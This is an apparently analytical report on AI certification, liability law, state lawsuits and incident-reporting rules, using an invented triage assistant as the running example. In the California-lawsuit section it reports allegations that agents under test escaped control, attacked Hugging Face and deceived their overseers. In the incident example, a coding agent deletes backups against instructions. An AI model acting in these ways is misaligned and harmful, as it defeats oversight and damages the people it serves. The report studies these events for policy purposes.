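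Another approach is to retest fewer products after an update. FDA received 491 applications for significant or minor changes to approved PMA devices in fiscal 2025, more than five times the number of new PMA applications and major supplements. A significant change took an average of 174 staff hours to review and a minor one 28, compared with 2,077 for a full review. Giving every change a full review would have taken more staff time than the office had.

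Approving changes in advance saves even more. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes together with the device, so the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. For the triage assistant, the plan could allow retraining every three months as long as the rate of serious errors on a secret set of patient messages stayed below a fixed limit. It would not cover connecting the assistant to the appointment system, which would need new tests. Advance approval suits AI products well because producers update them often, but the plan has to be specific, for the same reason as under the EU's rule on planned changes.

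Time limits are harder to get right. The FDA's main goals are to decide 90% of PMA applications within 180 days and 95% of 510(k)s within 90, not counting time spent waiting for the company to respond. Reviewers nearly always meet these limits but often use all the time they have. For applications from fiscal 2024, at least 40% of the PMA decisions without a panel came between day 178 and day 180. Leaving out the company's time also makes the process look faster than it is, since a 510(k) can meet the 90-day goal and still take 200 days.

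The next agreement between the FDA and the medical device industry may not make reviews much faster. The goal for total 510(k) review time was 128 days in 2023. The draft agreement sets it at 128 days for 2028 and lowers it to 112 by 2032, MedTech Dive reports.

Under default approval, a product could go ahead if the institute missed its deadline. US law already allows this for some clinical studies of medical devices, which can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application if an ethics board has approved them and the FDA has not objected. Default approval puts strong pressure on a slow office and prevents officials from blocking a product by doing nothing. But it is dangerous for high-risk products, because the institute is most likely to miss deadlines when it has too much to test. Producers could also benefit from submitting late or confusing documents. The 30-day limit in the American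 order has a similar effect.

For high-risk products, a better penalty for lateness is to make the institute explain the delay. When FDA has had a 510(k) for more than 100 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company, it gives the company written feedback and meets with it to agree on next steps, according to *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, a comparison of the two agreements by the consultancy Innolitics. An AI institute could do the same and publish how many cases are late. For the voluntary certificates of low-risk products, default approval would be reasonable only if the certificate recorded that the tests were unfinished, and few buyers would want such a certificate.

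### Small companies and the cost of waiting

The most common economic objection to requiring approval before release is that it protects large companies from new competitors. Many people raised it when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, collected comments on AI accountability. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) quotes a warning from Engine, a group that represents start-ups, that compulsory certification could create a "regulatory moat" around established companies. Another commenter pointed out that a licence requirement could delay repairs to faulty products people already use. NTIA concluded that certifying all AI systems would be impractical, and that any requirement to prove safety in advance has to be balanced against easy entry to the market.

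These are predictions rather than measurements, but the reasoning is sound. Suppose a start-up making a triage assistant has $2 million in the bank and spends $250,000 a month. A $150,000 test and a two-month wait would use up about a third of its money before it made a sale. A large software company could pay for both from other income and spread the cost of compliance staff over dozens of products.

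The usual reply is that tiers spare small companies, because most of them make low-risk products that can go straight to delivery. This is a strong reply for companies that make products like recipe chatbots, but not for start-ups in health or hiring. About a quarter of the German start-ups in the appliedAI Institute's study had at least one high-risk use. Tiers could even put such companies at a disadvantage, since investors may prefer products that avoid testing altogether.

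Lower fees can help. According to the Federal Register (2025), the FDA based its device fees for fiscal 2026 on a total of $366 million before inflation. The fee was about $579,000 for a premarket approval (PMA) and about $26,000 for a 510(k), the lighter route. Small businesses paid a quarter of either amount. An AI institute could use a similar scale, with large developers paying more than their own tests cost.

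A certificate may also help a little-known company. A clinic might trust a famous supplier without one, but would probably want independent evidence before buying from a start-up. NTIA thought that a rigorous voluntary scheme could encourage companies to compete on trustworthiness. But a start-up with eight months of money can't wait a year for a certificate. Lower fees don't shorten the queue, so having enough testers may matter more to small companies than cheap tests. The institute should also let any producer release an urgent safety repair at once and test it afterwards, unless the repair gives the product new capabilities.

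## Who is liable when a certified or uncertified deliverable causes harm

A certificate may help a start-up win customers, but Marcus did not specify what legal weight it would have in court, and his process has no rules on liability. Existing law would therefore determine who pays when a product injures someone.

Suppose the clinic's triage assistant mistakes a man's heart attack for indigestion, and the nurse follows the order it suggests. He waits two hours and suffers permanent heart damage. On one route, the institute had wrongly rated the assistant low-risk, and the clinic had bought it by direct delivery. On the other, the institute had rated it high-risk and external testers had passed it. Under American law, his main claims would look roughly like this:

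| Whom he might sue | After direct delivery | After certified delivery |
|---|---|---|
| The producer | Negligence or a defective product | The same, but the producer can point to the certificate |
| The clinic | Careless choice of software, or careless use of it | Mostly careless use |
| The tester | Nobody to sue | Careless testing |
| The government | The wrong low rating, though the claim would usually fail | Careless oversight of the certificate, with the same difficulty |

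### What the producer and the clinic can agree

In direct delivery, the contract between the producer and the clinic might cap the producer's share of any compensation at $100,000 and make the clinic pay the rest. The cap binds the two companies, but the patient never signed the contract, so it can't take away his claim against either of them.

American courts once made it hard for injured people to sue a manufacturer they had no contract with. The turning point was *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), in which a car's wooden wheel collapsed and injured the driver. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and sold the car to a dealer. New York's highest court held that Buick still owed a duty of care to the car's likely users and should have inspected the wheel. A company that builds a triage assistant on another company's foundation model is in a similar position to Buick.

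The contract still affects who pays in the end. Suppose a court awards the patient $2 million and lets him collect all of it from either the producer or the clinic. If the contract caps the producer's liability at $100,000 and the producer pays the full award, it can demand $1.9 million from the clinic. If the clinic is bankrupt, the producer bears the whole loss despite the cap.

The clinic might also ask patients to waive their right to sue. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had required on admission, partly because people who need treatment are in no position to bargain.

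### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), apply to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. They require a manufacturer to compensate people injured by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The rules cover software, including AI, and no contract can limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

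A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be hard if he had to explain why a language model misread his symptoms. The directive therefore tells courts to presume a defect in certain cases:

- The producer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has required.
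- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- The case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

The producer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In the directive's explanatory recitals, the European Union mentions machine learning as a possible source of excessive difficulty and says that a claimant does not have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that difficulty.

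These rules would give a missing certificate more weight than a valid one. If the law required a certificate for triage software and the producer delivered the software without one, a court might presume that it was defective. But a court would not presume the opposite because of a valid certificate, and a producer that had met every requirement could still lose. If the institute wrongly rated the software as low risk, that would also weaken the patient's case, because the producer would not have broken any certification rule.

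A certificate might help a producer argue that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. But this defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, so it fails if a better test would have found the fault. Countries can also restrict the defence. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, Finland's draft law leaves it out, while Sweden and Germany plan to keep it. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt their national laws, and by June only Hungary had done so.

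The directive fits Marcus's chain of deliverables fairly well. If a defect in the foundation model made the assistant defective, the patient could claim the full amount from either the model's developer or the assistant's producer. A clinic that connected the assistant to its appointment system might become liable as a manufacturer if the change was substantial and outside the original producer's control. A manufacturer that uses a small software company's component can agree to waive any right to recover money from that company, but the waiver does not affect the patient's claim.

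Many of the harms that could justify a high risk rating fall outside these rules. Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury, and damage to property or data, with exclusions for professional use. If the coding agent deleted a company's customer records, the company could not claim under the directive. A job applicant whom hiring software had rejected unfairly could not claim either, because the directive does not cover discrimination by itself. It also excludes free open-source software supplied outside a business, and it does not list testers or regulators among those liable.

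The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people prove fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament discussed the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

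### How much a certificate should protect the producer

In the United States, the patient could claim that the producer was negligent or that the assistant was a defective product. Courts have not settled when software counts as a product, though in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed.

A legislature could let a certificate defeat such claims completely. It could instead make the court presume that the producer took reasonable care, or treat the certificate as one piece of evidence. The choice affects what producers do after certification. Suppose a producer learns of a fault that will cause two injuries next year, with damages of $500,000 each, and that a repair would cost $200,000. A producer that considers only money will make the repair if

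*q* × *D* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that an injured person wins, *D* is the total damages and *c* is the cost of the repair. If the certificate is a full defence, *q* is zero and the repair never pays. If the certificate creates a presumption that only 10% of injured people can overcome, the expected cost of the claims is $100,000, which is still too little. If half of them can win, it is $500,000 and the producer makes the repair.

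California considered all three options in successive versions of one bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In March 2025, the bill made certification by a private organisation a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. A month later, its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care that other evidence could overcome. The final version drops both and treats an audit under the new standards as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm.

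The governor signed the best-known safe-harbour bill in September 2026, but the final version has no safe harbour. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. By 2028, a state agency must set the requirements for becoming an independent verification organisation, but companies don't have to hire one.

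Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced another bill, the RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish technical information about their models. An injured patient might then have to recover damages mainly from the clinic, which has less control over the model than the developer.

The main argument for a safe harbour is that it would strongly encourage companies to volunteer for testing. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* defended the certification version as a predictable framework that avoided heavy regulation, though it urged caution about who would do the certifying. Academics who supported the bill thought independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency could. Companies would also know what was required of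 them before an accident, rather than learning it from a jury afterwards.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) contains the strongest objections. The committee's staff imagined a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, uses it anyway and kills a pedestrian. Under the original bill, the pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The staff also expected certifiers to lower their standards to win business. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

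The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts can already consider whether a company followed a good standard, so following one helps the company without a special defence. If the standard is poor, the injured person should still be able to recover damages. Their argument is sound, although these lawyers earn money from lawsuits. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, partly because it thought terms such as "heightened care" were too vague.

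The compromise of April 2025 would probably have changed less than either side expected. In a negligence case, the patient already has to prove that the producer was careless. A presumption of care that disappears when the patient brings contrary evidence adds little to that burden, although it might discourage some claims or lead to lower settlements. The presumption is also no defense to a strict liability claim, which does not depend on carelessness.

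Treating the certificate as evidence seems best for now, because a court can compare what the testers checked with what went wrong. The certificate would strongly support the producer if the testers had tried hundreds of messages from heart patients who described their pain as indigestion, but it would be almost irrelevant if they had checked only for offensive language.

Liability is harder to decide when a certificate states a failure rate. Suppose a health regulator accepts one serious error in 10,000 triage decisions, and one such error leaves a patient with a damaged heart. The producer may have done everything the regulator asked, so a negligence claim would probably fail.

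Since 1988, the United States has compensated people injured by vaccines from a dedicated fund. A tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents pays for the fund, and manufacturers get considerable protection from lawsuits. An AI safe harbour could include such a fund. If one use in 100,000 caused an injury costing $500,000, the fund would need $5 per use. Producers with worse records should pay more, or they would have less reason to improve.

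### When federal review blocks a claim

American courts have decided how two of the routes to market for medical devices affect lawsuits. In 1976, Congress barred states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. Manufacturers argued that this ban also blocked injury claims, because a jury that finds a design unsafe in effect sets a requirement.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The pacemaker had reached the market through the lighter 510(k) route. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed because the FDA had reviewed the pacemaker for equivalence to an existing device and had not required a particular design. The Court noted that such a review took about 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

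In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst in a patient's artery during a heart procedure after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, and the US Supreme Court held by eight to one that this review had imposed federal requirements specific to the device. Those requirements barred state claims that would demand something different. Patients can still sue if a manufacturer breaks the federal requirements and state law gives them a matching claim.

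If the triage assistant counted as a medical device, these cases would apply to it directly. The patient could probably sue over its design if the FDA had cleared it through the 510(k) route, but might lose that claim if the FDA had granted it premarket approval. Even then, he might still have a claim if the producer had delivered a different model from the one the FDA approved.

A certificate from Marcus's institute would not by itself block state claims. The earlier bar on such claims depended on a clause Congress had written, and Marcus proposed no such law. If Congress added one for certified AI, people injured by the most dangerous products could have the fewest claims.

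In *Riegel*, Justice Antonin Scalia supported barring some lawsuits over FDA-approved devices by arguing that a jury sees the patient a device has injured but not the patients it has helped, while the FDA weighs both. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that Congress had passed the 1976 medical device law to protect consumers and had not meant to take away their remedies. Her point seems especially strong for AI, because testers cannot yet examine a general-purpose system as thoroughly as the FDA examines a catheter.

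### The clinic's share

The clinic has to use reasonable care in choosing its software and in treating patients. A certificate would help the clinic defend its choice of software, but would not excuse a nurse who saw the man sweating and clutching his chest and left him near the end of the queue because the software had put him there.

After direct delivery, the clinic could reply that it had relied on the government's low rating. This might persuade a court if the clinic had no reason to doubt the rating. It would be much less persuasive if the software was advertised as a way to prioritise emergencies, since the clinic should then have realised that the rating was odd.

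A clinic that buys the same uncertified software as every other clinic might still be liable for harm the software causes. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed the weather forecast and lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If certified triage software were available at a reasonable price, a court could apply the same reasoning to a clinic that bought an uncertified product.

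Testing can affect liability even where no law requires it. After the US executive order of June 2026, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become a standard of care in practice, so a developer that refuses government testing may have to explain the refusal to a jury.

### When a tester misses the fault

The patient has no contract with the tester, so he would have to sue for negligence. In many American states, a company that does safety work for someone else can owe a duty to outsiders if its carelessness increases their risk, if it has taken over a duty owed to them, or if the harm happens because someone relied on its work. The patient would also have to show that a competent test would probably have found the fault and led to a repair. A tester that misses a rare fault in 3,000 careful trials isn't necessarily negligent.

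In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* for negligent misrepresentation after she slipped in new shoes that carried the magazine's seal. The publisher had neither made nor sold the shoes, but she had relied on the seal when she bought them. The triage patient probably never saw a certificate, so he would need to show that the clinic had relied on one or that the tester had taken on a duty to patients.

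The English case *Perrett v Collins* (1998) is a closer comparison. A passenger was injured when a kit-built light aircraft crashed, and the Court of Appeal held that the inspector who had certified it as fit to fly owed the passenger a duty of care. His role was to protect people on board, who had no realistic way to inspect the plane. Patients likewise have no realistic way to inspect triage software.

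The most important litigation against a product certifier concerned breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which had secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was the notified body that assessed the manufacturer's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, it visited the manufacturer eight times, always with advance notice, and never inspected its business records or had the implants tested.

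Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed in 2012 and sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. The court said that notified bodies' work was meant to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients could claim compensation.

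National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in a 2020 case it held that notified bodies can in principle be liable to patients. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. EU medical device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

Marcus's institute could reduce this uncertainty by specifying what testers must examine and when they must investigate a suspicious result further. Otherwise, a tester could argue that nobody had asked it to look for the fault. The rules should also require insurance. If one test in 50 led to a $2 million judgment, liability would add $40,000 to the average cost of a test. That would be affordable for a $150,000 test of triage software, but a single catastrophic claim over a frontier model could bankrupt any testing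 firm.

### Suing over the government's rating

The US government generally can't be sued without its consent. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress allowed many negligence claims but made an exception for discretionary functions, meaning decisions that involve judgement based on public policy. Most complaints that the institute rated a deliverable's risk too low would run into this exception.

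*United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) arose partly from a 1973 fire on a Boeing 707 that killed most of the people on board and seemed to have started in a lavatory waste bin. The airline and the victims' families said the government had negligently certified the aircraft without checking that the bin met fire safety rules. The Supreme Court rejected the claims. Regulators could not inspect everything, so they had left the main responsibility with manufacturers and made spot checks. The Court held that this use of limited staff was a policy choice that judges should not second-guess.

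The exception has limits, as *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) showed. A baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine and become almost completely paralysed. His family said officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the rules required, and had approved the release of a batch that failed the safety standards. The Court unanimously allowed the case to continue, because an official has no discretion for the exception to protect when a rule specifies exactly what the official must do. The Court did not decide whether the officials had been negligent.

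For the triage assistant, much would depend on how the institute wrote its rating rules. If they told officials to weigh the severity and likelihood of harm, a wrong low rating would probably be protected. If they required a high rating for any software that ranks patients, an official who rated the assistant low would have broken a specific instruction, and the patient's claim might survive. A clerical error, such as entering another product's rating, is harder to classify because it involves no obvious policy judgement. Even if the exception didn't apply, the patient would still have to show that a private company in the same position would have been liable under state law.

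Producers need precise rules to predict their ratings, but precise rules make it easier to sue the government over mistakes, so an institute worried about lawsuits might prefer vague ones. Congress could reduce the problem by paying limited compensation for clear rating errors, without opening every policy decision to review.

If the clinic wanted its money back, it would also face the 1946 law's exclusion of claims that arise from misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple who had paid too much for a house after a careless federal appraisal could not recover the difference. A clinic that bought bad software because it trusted a low risk rating would probably be unable to recover its money either.

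### Suits by state governments

A state can also sue a producer without waiting for an injured person to do so. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face by agents OpenAI was testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by the community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that it acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators after publicly disclosing only 27.

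He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to its published technical reports and its new safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

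The case matters for Marcus's process because it concerns conduct before delivery. Product liability usually begins when a producer puts a product on the market, so it fits poorly with an agent that escapes during a test. The public nuisance claim does not depend on a sale. If it succeeds, a developer could be liable for dangerous testing even if it never asked the institute for a rating.

The deception claim could apply to certificates too. If the triage assistant's producer advertised it as "certified safe" when the testers had checked only its resistance to hacking, a state could sue before any patient was hurt. But the attorney general is suing for court orders, penalties, the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of profits. A similar suit over the assistant would not compensate the patient for his heart damage, so he would still need to bring his own claim.

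California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted only the 53 or so incidents that OpenAI allegedly did not disclose, the two defendants would owe about $265,000. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on a count of individual marketing communications. Given OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models could matter more than either sum.

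Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on broader grounds in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit seeks damages and that its ten counts include negligence and strict liability as well as deception and public nuisance. The Florida case concerns a product that the public already uses, so it may show more than California's about how courts will treat an ordinary uncertified chatbot.

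## Incident reports, repairs and repeat testing after delivery

Lawsuits spread news of faulty products slowly. The triage patient's claim could take years, and other clinics would keep using the same software in the meantime. In the second half of his proposal, Marcus tried to shorten that delay with a shared incident database. Testers and consumers would report problems to the database, the institute would monitor it, and other consumers of the same deliverable would receive warnings and, later, fixes.

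The tiers depend heavily on this database because user reports are the main evidence for whether a product sent by direct delivery was wrongly rated low-risk.

### What an entry would contain

Marcus listed eight fields for each entry. The table fills them in for an invented fault in the triage assistant.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 2027-0418 |
| Software | Triage assistant 3.2, built on version 5 of a base model |
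| Description | Ranks patients' messages by urgency for a nurse |
| Incident | Overlooked "not" in "the pain does not stop when I rest"; the patient waited two hours |
| Repair status | Cause found, fix in preparation |
| Test results | Passed 3,000 messages before delivery; failed 11 of 200 long messages afterwards |
| Risk rating | High |
| Warnings | Nurses should read messages of more than 300 words themselves |

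The warning may be the most useful field at first, because a clinic can act on it before anybody has a fix. A producer that runs the software on its own computers can repair it for every customer at once. But if each clinic runs its own copy, a repair status of "repaired" may mean only that a fix exists, so the database should also record how many customers have installed it.

A fix also needs testing. For a certified product, the testers can run the saved messages again and add new ones that target the fault. A product that took the direct route has no external test set, so nobody outside the company can easily check whether the repair broke something else.

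### One fault in three products

Suppose the fault lies in the base model that the triage assistant shares with the recipe chatbot and the coding agent. In long messages, the model sometimes overlooks words such as "not" and "can't". Only 20 of the 3,000 messages in the certification test were long enough to trigger the fault. At the failure rate found later, the test had about a one-in-three chance of producing no failures.

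After the clinic's report, the producer gives the same long messages to the unmodified base model and sees the same mistakes, which suggests that the producer's fine-tuning did not cause them. The institute then searches the database for reports about other products built on version 5. It finds a shopper's complaint that the recipe chatbot suggested walnut bread after a long message that included "my son can't eat nuts". It also finds a report that the coding agent deleted old backups after a customer had told it not to.

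If 40 products share a base model and each producer gets one strange report a year, no producer has much reason to suspect a common cause, but an institute that sees all 40 reports does. The institute can warn every producer and ask the laboratory that developed the base model to repair it. After the laboratory releases the repaired model, each producer has to test its own product again.

In practice, investigators often lack the information to do this. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a discussion among 36 experts in London in December 2025. It notes that investigators frequently can't tell which system was involved, how its base model had been modified or where else it was running. Confidentiality clauses typically prevent the companies in the chain from seeing each other's data. Marcus's rating step could help if producers had to name their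 base model and its version when they applied for a rating, because the institute would then already have a list of the products to check.

Some incidents have no software fix. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 real cases and identified six ways in which AI leads to harm. Besides AI errors, these include deliberate misuse, failures of human oversight and "integration harm", a side effect of how an organisation uses a system. If nurses stopped reading messages because the assistant was usually right, the clinic would need to change its routine, and the database would need to distribute that advice as well as software.

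### Finding the wrong low ratings

In the earlier example of 10,000 deliverables, 50 of the 8,600 low ratings were wrong, or about one in 172. Suppose that 30% of the wrongly rated products lead to a serious report in their first year, compared with 2% of the other low-rated products. The institute would have reports on 15 of the wrongly rated products and 171 of the others. About one in 12 of the products with reports would have a wrong rating, so checking them would find wrong ratings roughly 14 times as often as checking low-rated products at random.

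But 35 dangerous products would still have no report against them, and the other 15 may already have hurt people. Incident reports can therefore correct some rating mistakes but can't replace careful rating.

EU law has a procedure for correcting a risk rating that is too low. Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, a national authority can evaluate a system whose producer claimed an exemption from the high-risk tier. If the authority decides that the system belongs in that tier, the producer must make it comply with the rules or face fines.

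### When to rate again or withdraw a certificate

Marcus did not specify which reports should change a rating. A reasonable rule would start a review after any credible report of these kinds:

- The product seriously injured somebody, or would have done if a person had not stepped in.
- Consumers are using it for something the rating did not consider, such as asking a recipe chatbot about a child's allergies.
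- It took an action that it had no permission to take.
- The institute has found a serious fault in one of its components.

A single report should be enough to start the review but not to change the rating, since a competitor could invent one. If an injury might soon happen again, the institute could require extra safeguards while it investigates.

Certifiers need options other than withdrawing a certificate, because withdrawal can also do harm. A clinic that suddenly loses its triage software may have nothing to replace it with. According to the European Commission, EU law lets a notified body suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if a system no longer meets the requirements and the producer doesn't correct the problem. For the triage assistant, a restriction to messages of up to 300 words would protect patients and keep most of the benefit. Withdrawal would make sense if the producer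 missed the repair deadline or had hidden the fault from the testers.

A product can fail occasionally and still meet a certificate that allows a stated failure rate. A limit of one serious error in 10,000 decisions allows an average of five in 50,000. A product exactly at the limit would make ten or more errors in 50,000 decisions about 3% of the time, so the institute could suspend the certificate at ten and rarely punish a producer for bad luck. It should still investigate each error, because five errors with the same cause are more worrying than five unrelated ones.

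The institute may be the wrong body to order a withdrawal. Companies give safety institutes early access to their models partly because the institutes don't punish them, and The Future Society warns that enforcement duties would undermine this relationship. The institute could analyse the reports and leave withdrawal orders to a regulator. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, national authorities can already require a producer to withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system.

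### Why the number of reports misleads

The number of reports about a product is roughly

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported.

A popular product with careful customers can therefore look worse than a dangerous one that few people use.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 100 |
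| Share reported | 10% | 5% |
| Reports | 10 | 5 |

Product A has twice as many reports as product B, but product B fails 100 times as often. The institute could ask producers how many times each product was used, but it is harder to find out what share of failures people report. For triage software, it could compare patient records from a sample of clinics with the reports those clinics filed.

Marcus's database would also mix faults found in testing with problems found in use. A thoroughly tested product could then have dozens of entries and an untested one none, and a buyer who counted entries would prefer the untested product. The database should list the two kinds of entry separately.

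### The volunteer database

The AI Incident Database, which Marcus cited in his comment, is the best-known collection of AI incident reports. In autumn 2025, Hoffmann counted more than 1,200 incidents since its launch in November 2020, including 279 added so far in 2025. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide what to include. One entry may cover several instances of harm.

The database relies on journalism, so it overrepresents events that attract attention. A deepfake of a celebrity is more likely to reach a newspaper than a slightly unfair scheduling program. Hoffmann concluded from the database's cases that harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capability, because many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. This supports Marcus's decision to rate applications as well as base models. But Hoffmann's finding is subject to the same selection problem, and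 past incidents are poor evidence about rare disasters that have not happened yet.

Sean McGregor, the project's founder, began work on it in 2018 and expected companies and governments to build collections that would connect with his. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) wrote that this had not happened as he had hoped. Companies know the most about their own failures, but a written account of a harm can become evidence against them in court. Many record user complaints and software bugs instead, without calling them incidents.

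McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make a company's own products safer, but other clinics would learn nothing from the incidents. Aviation has a better compromise, in which American pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA and usually avoid a penalty if they do so promptly. An AI law could similarly prevent patients' lawyers from using an incident report in court, while still letting them obtain the underlying records.

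McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because governments already have experience with databases of software vulnerabilities and companies object less. He pointed to H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting. Starting with security incidents would be practical, but it would delay reports of wrong medical advice, the kind of fault that a mistaken low rating would let through.

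### What the reporting laws require

California and New York require developers to report only extreme events. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
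3. A developer loses control of a model, and somebody is killed or injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A frontier developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The heart patient's case would not qualify, because a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model for a clinic is unlikely to be a frontier developer, and a misread message is not a loss of control. Even the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify. It injured nobody, so it would have to fall under the fourth heading, and lawyers could argue about whether the agents' deception made a catastrophe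 more likely.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) covers the same four kinds of incident but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher.

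Both states ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Neither form asks about a repair. Members of the public can also file reports, in California through a confidential website described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but officials don't have to review them. The reports are exempt from public records laws. Each state produces an annual summary, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, but the names are removed, so a clinic could not use it to find out whether its own software was affected.

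*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, says California has yet to decide how officials will sort the reports they receive. It also recommends that the state make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

The EU's rules are broader. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the producer of a high-risk system must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within ten if somebody has died and two if the incident is a widespread infringement or disrupts critical infrastructure. The producer must then investigate and take corrective action, and the national authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

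The producer also can't alter the system in a way that might hide the cause of an incident until it has told the authorities. This could delay an urgent repair by a few hours, but saving a copy of the faulty version would protect the evidence without leaving patients at risk.

These duties have formally applied since August 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). But the rules that define a high-risk system have been postponed until at least December 2027 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect until then. For AI in medical devices, the duty covers only violations of fundamental rights, and device law governs reports of injuries.

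Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office. The Commission has published a form for this and said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This may make lawyers less nervous about filing, but it doesn't stop an injured person from suing.

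| Scheme | Who reports | Deadline | What the public sees | Does anyone follow up on repairs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus's proposal | Testers and consumers | None stated | Not settled, but consumers get warnings | Yes, through the repair status |
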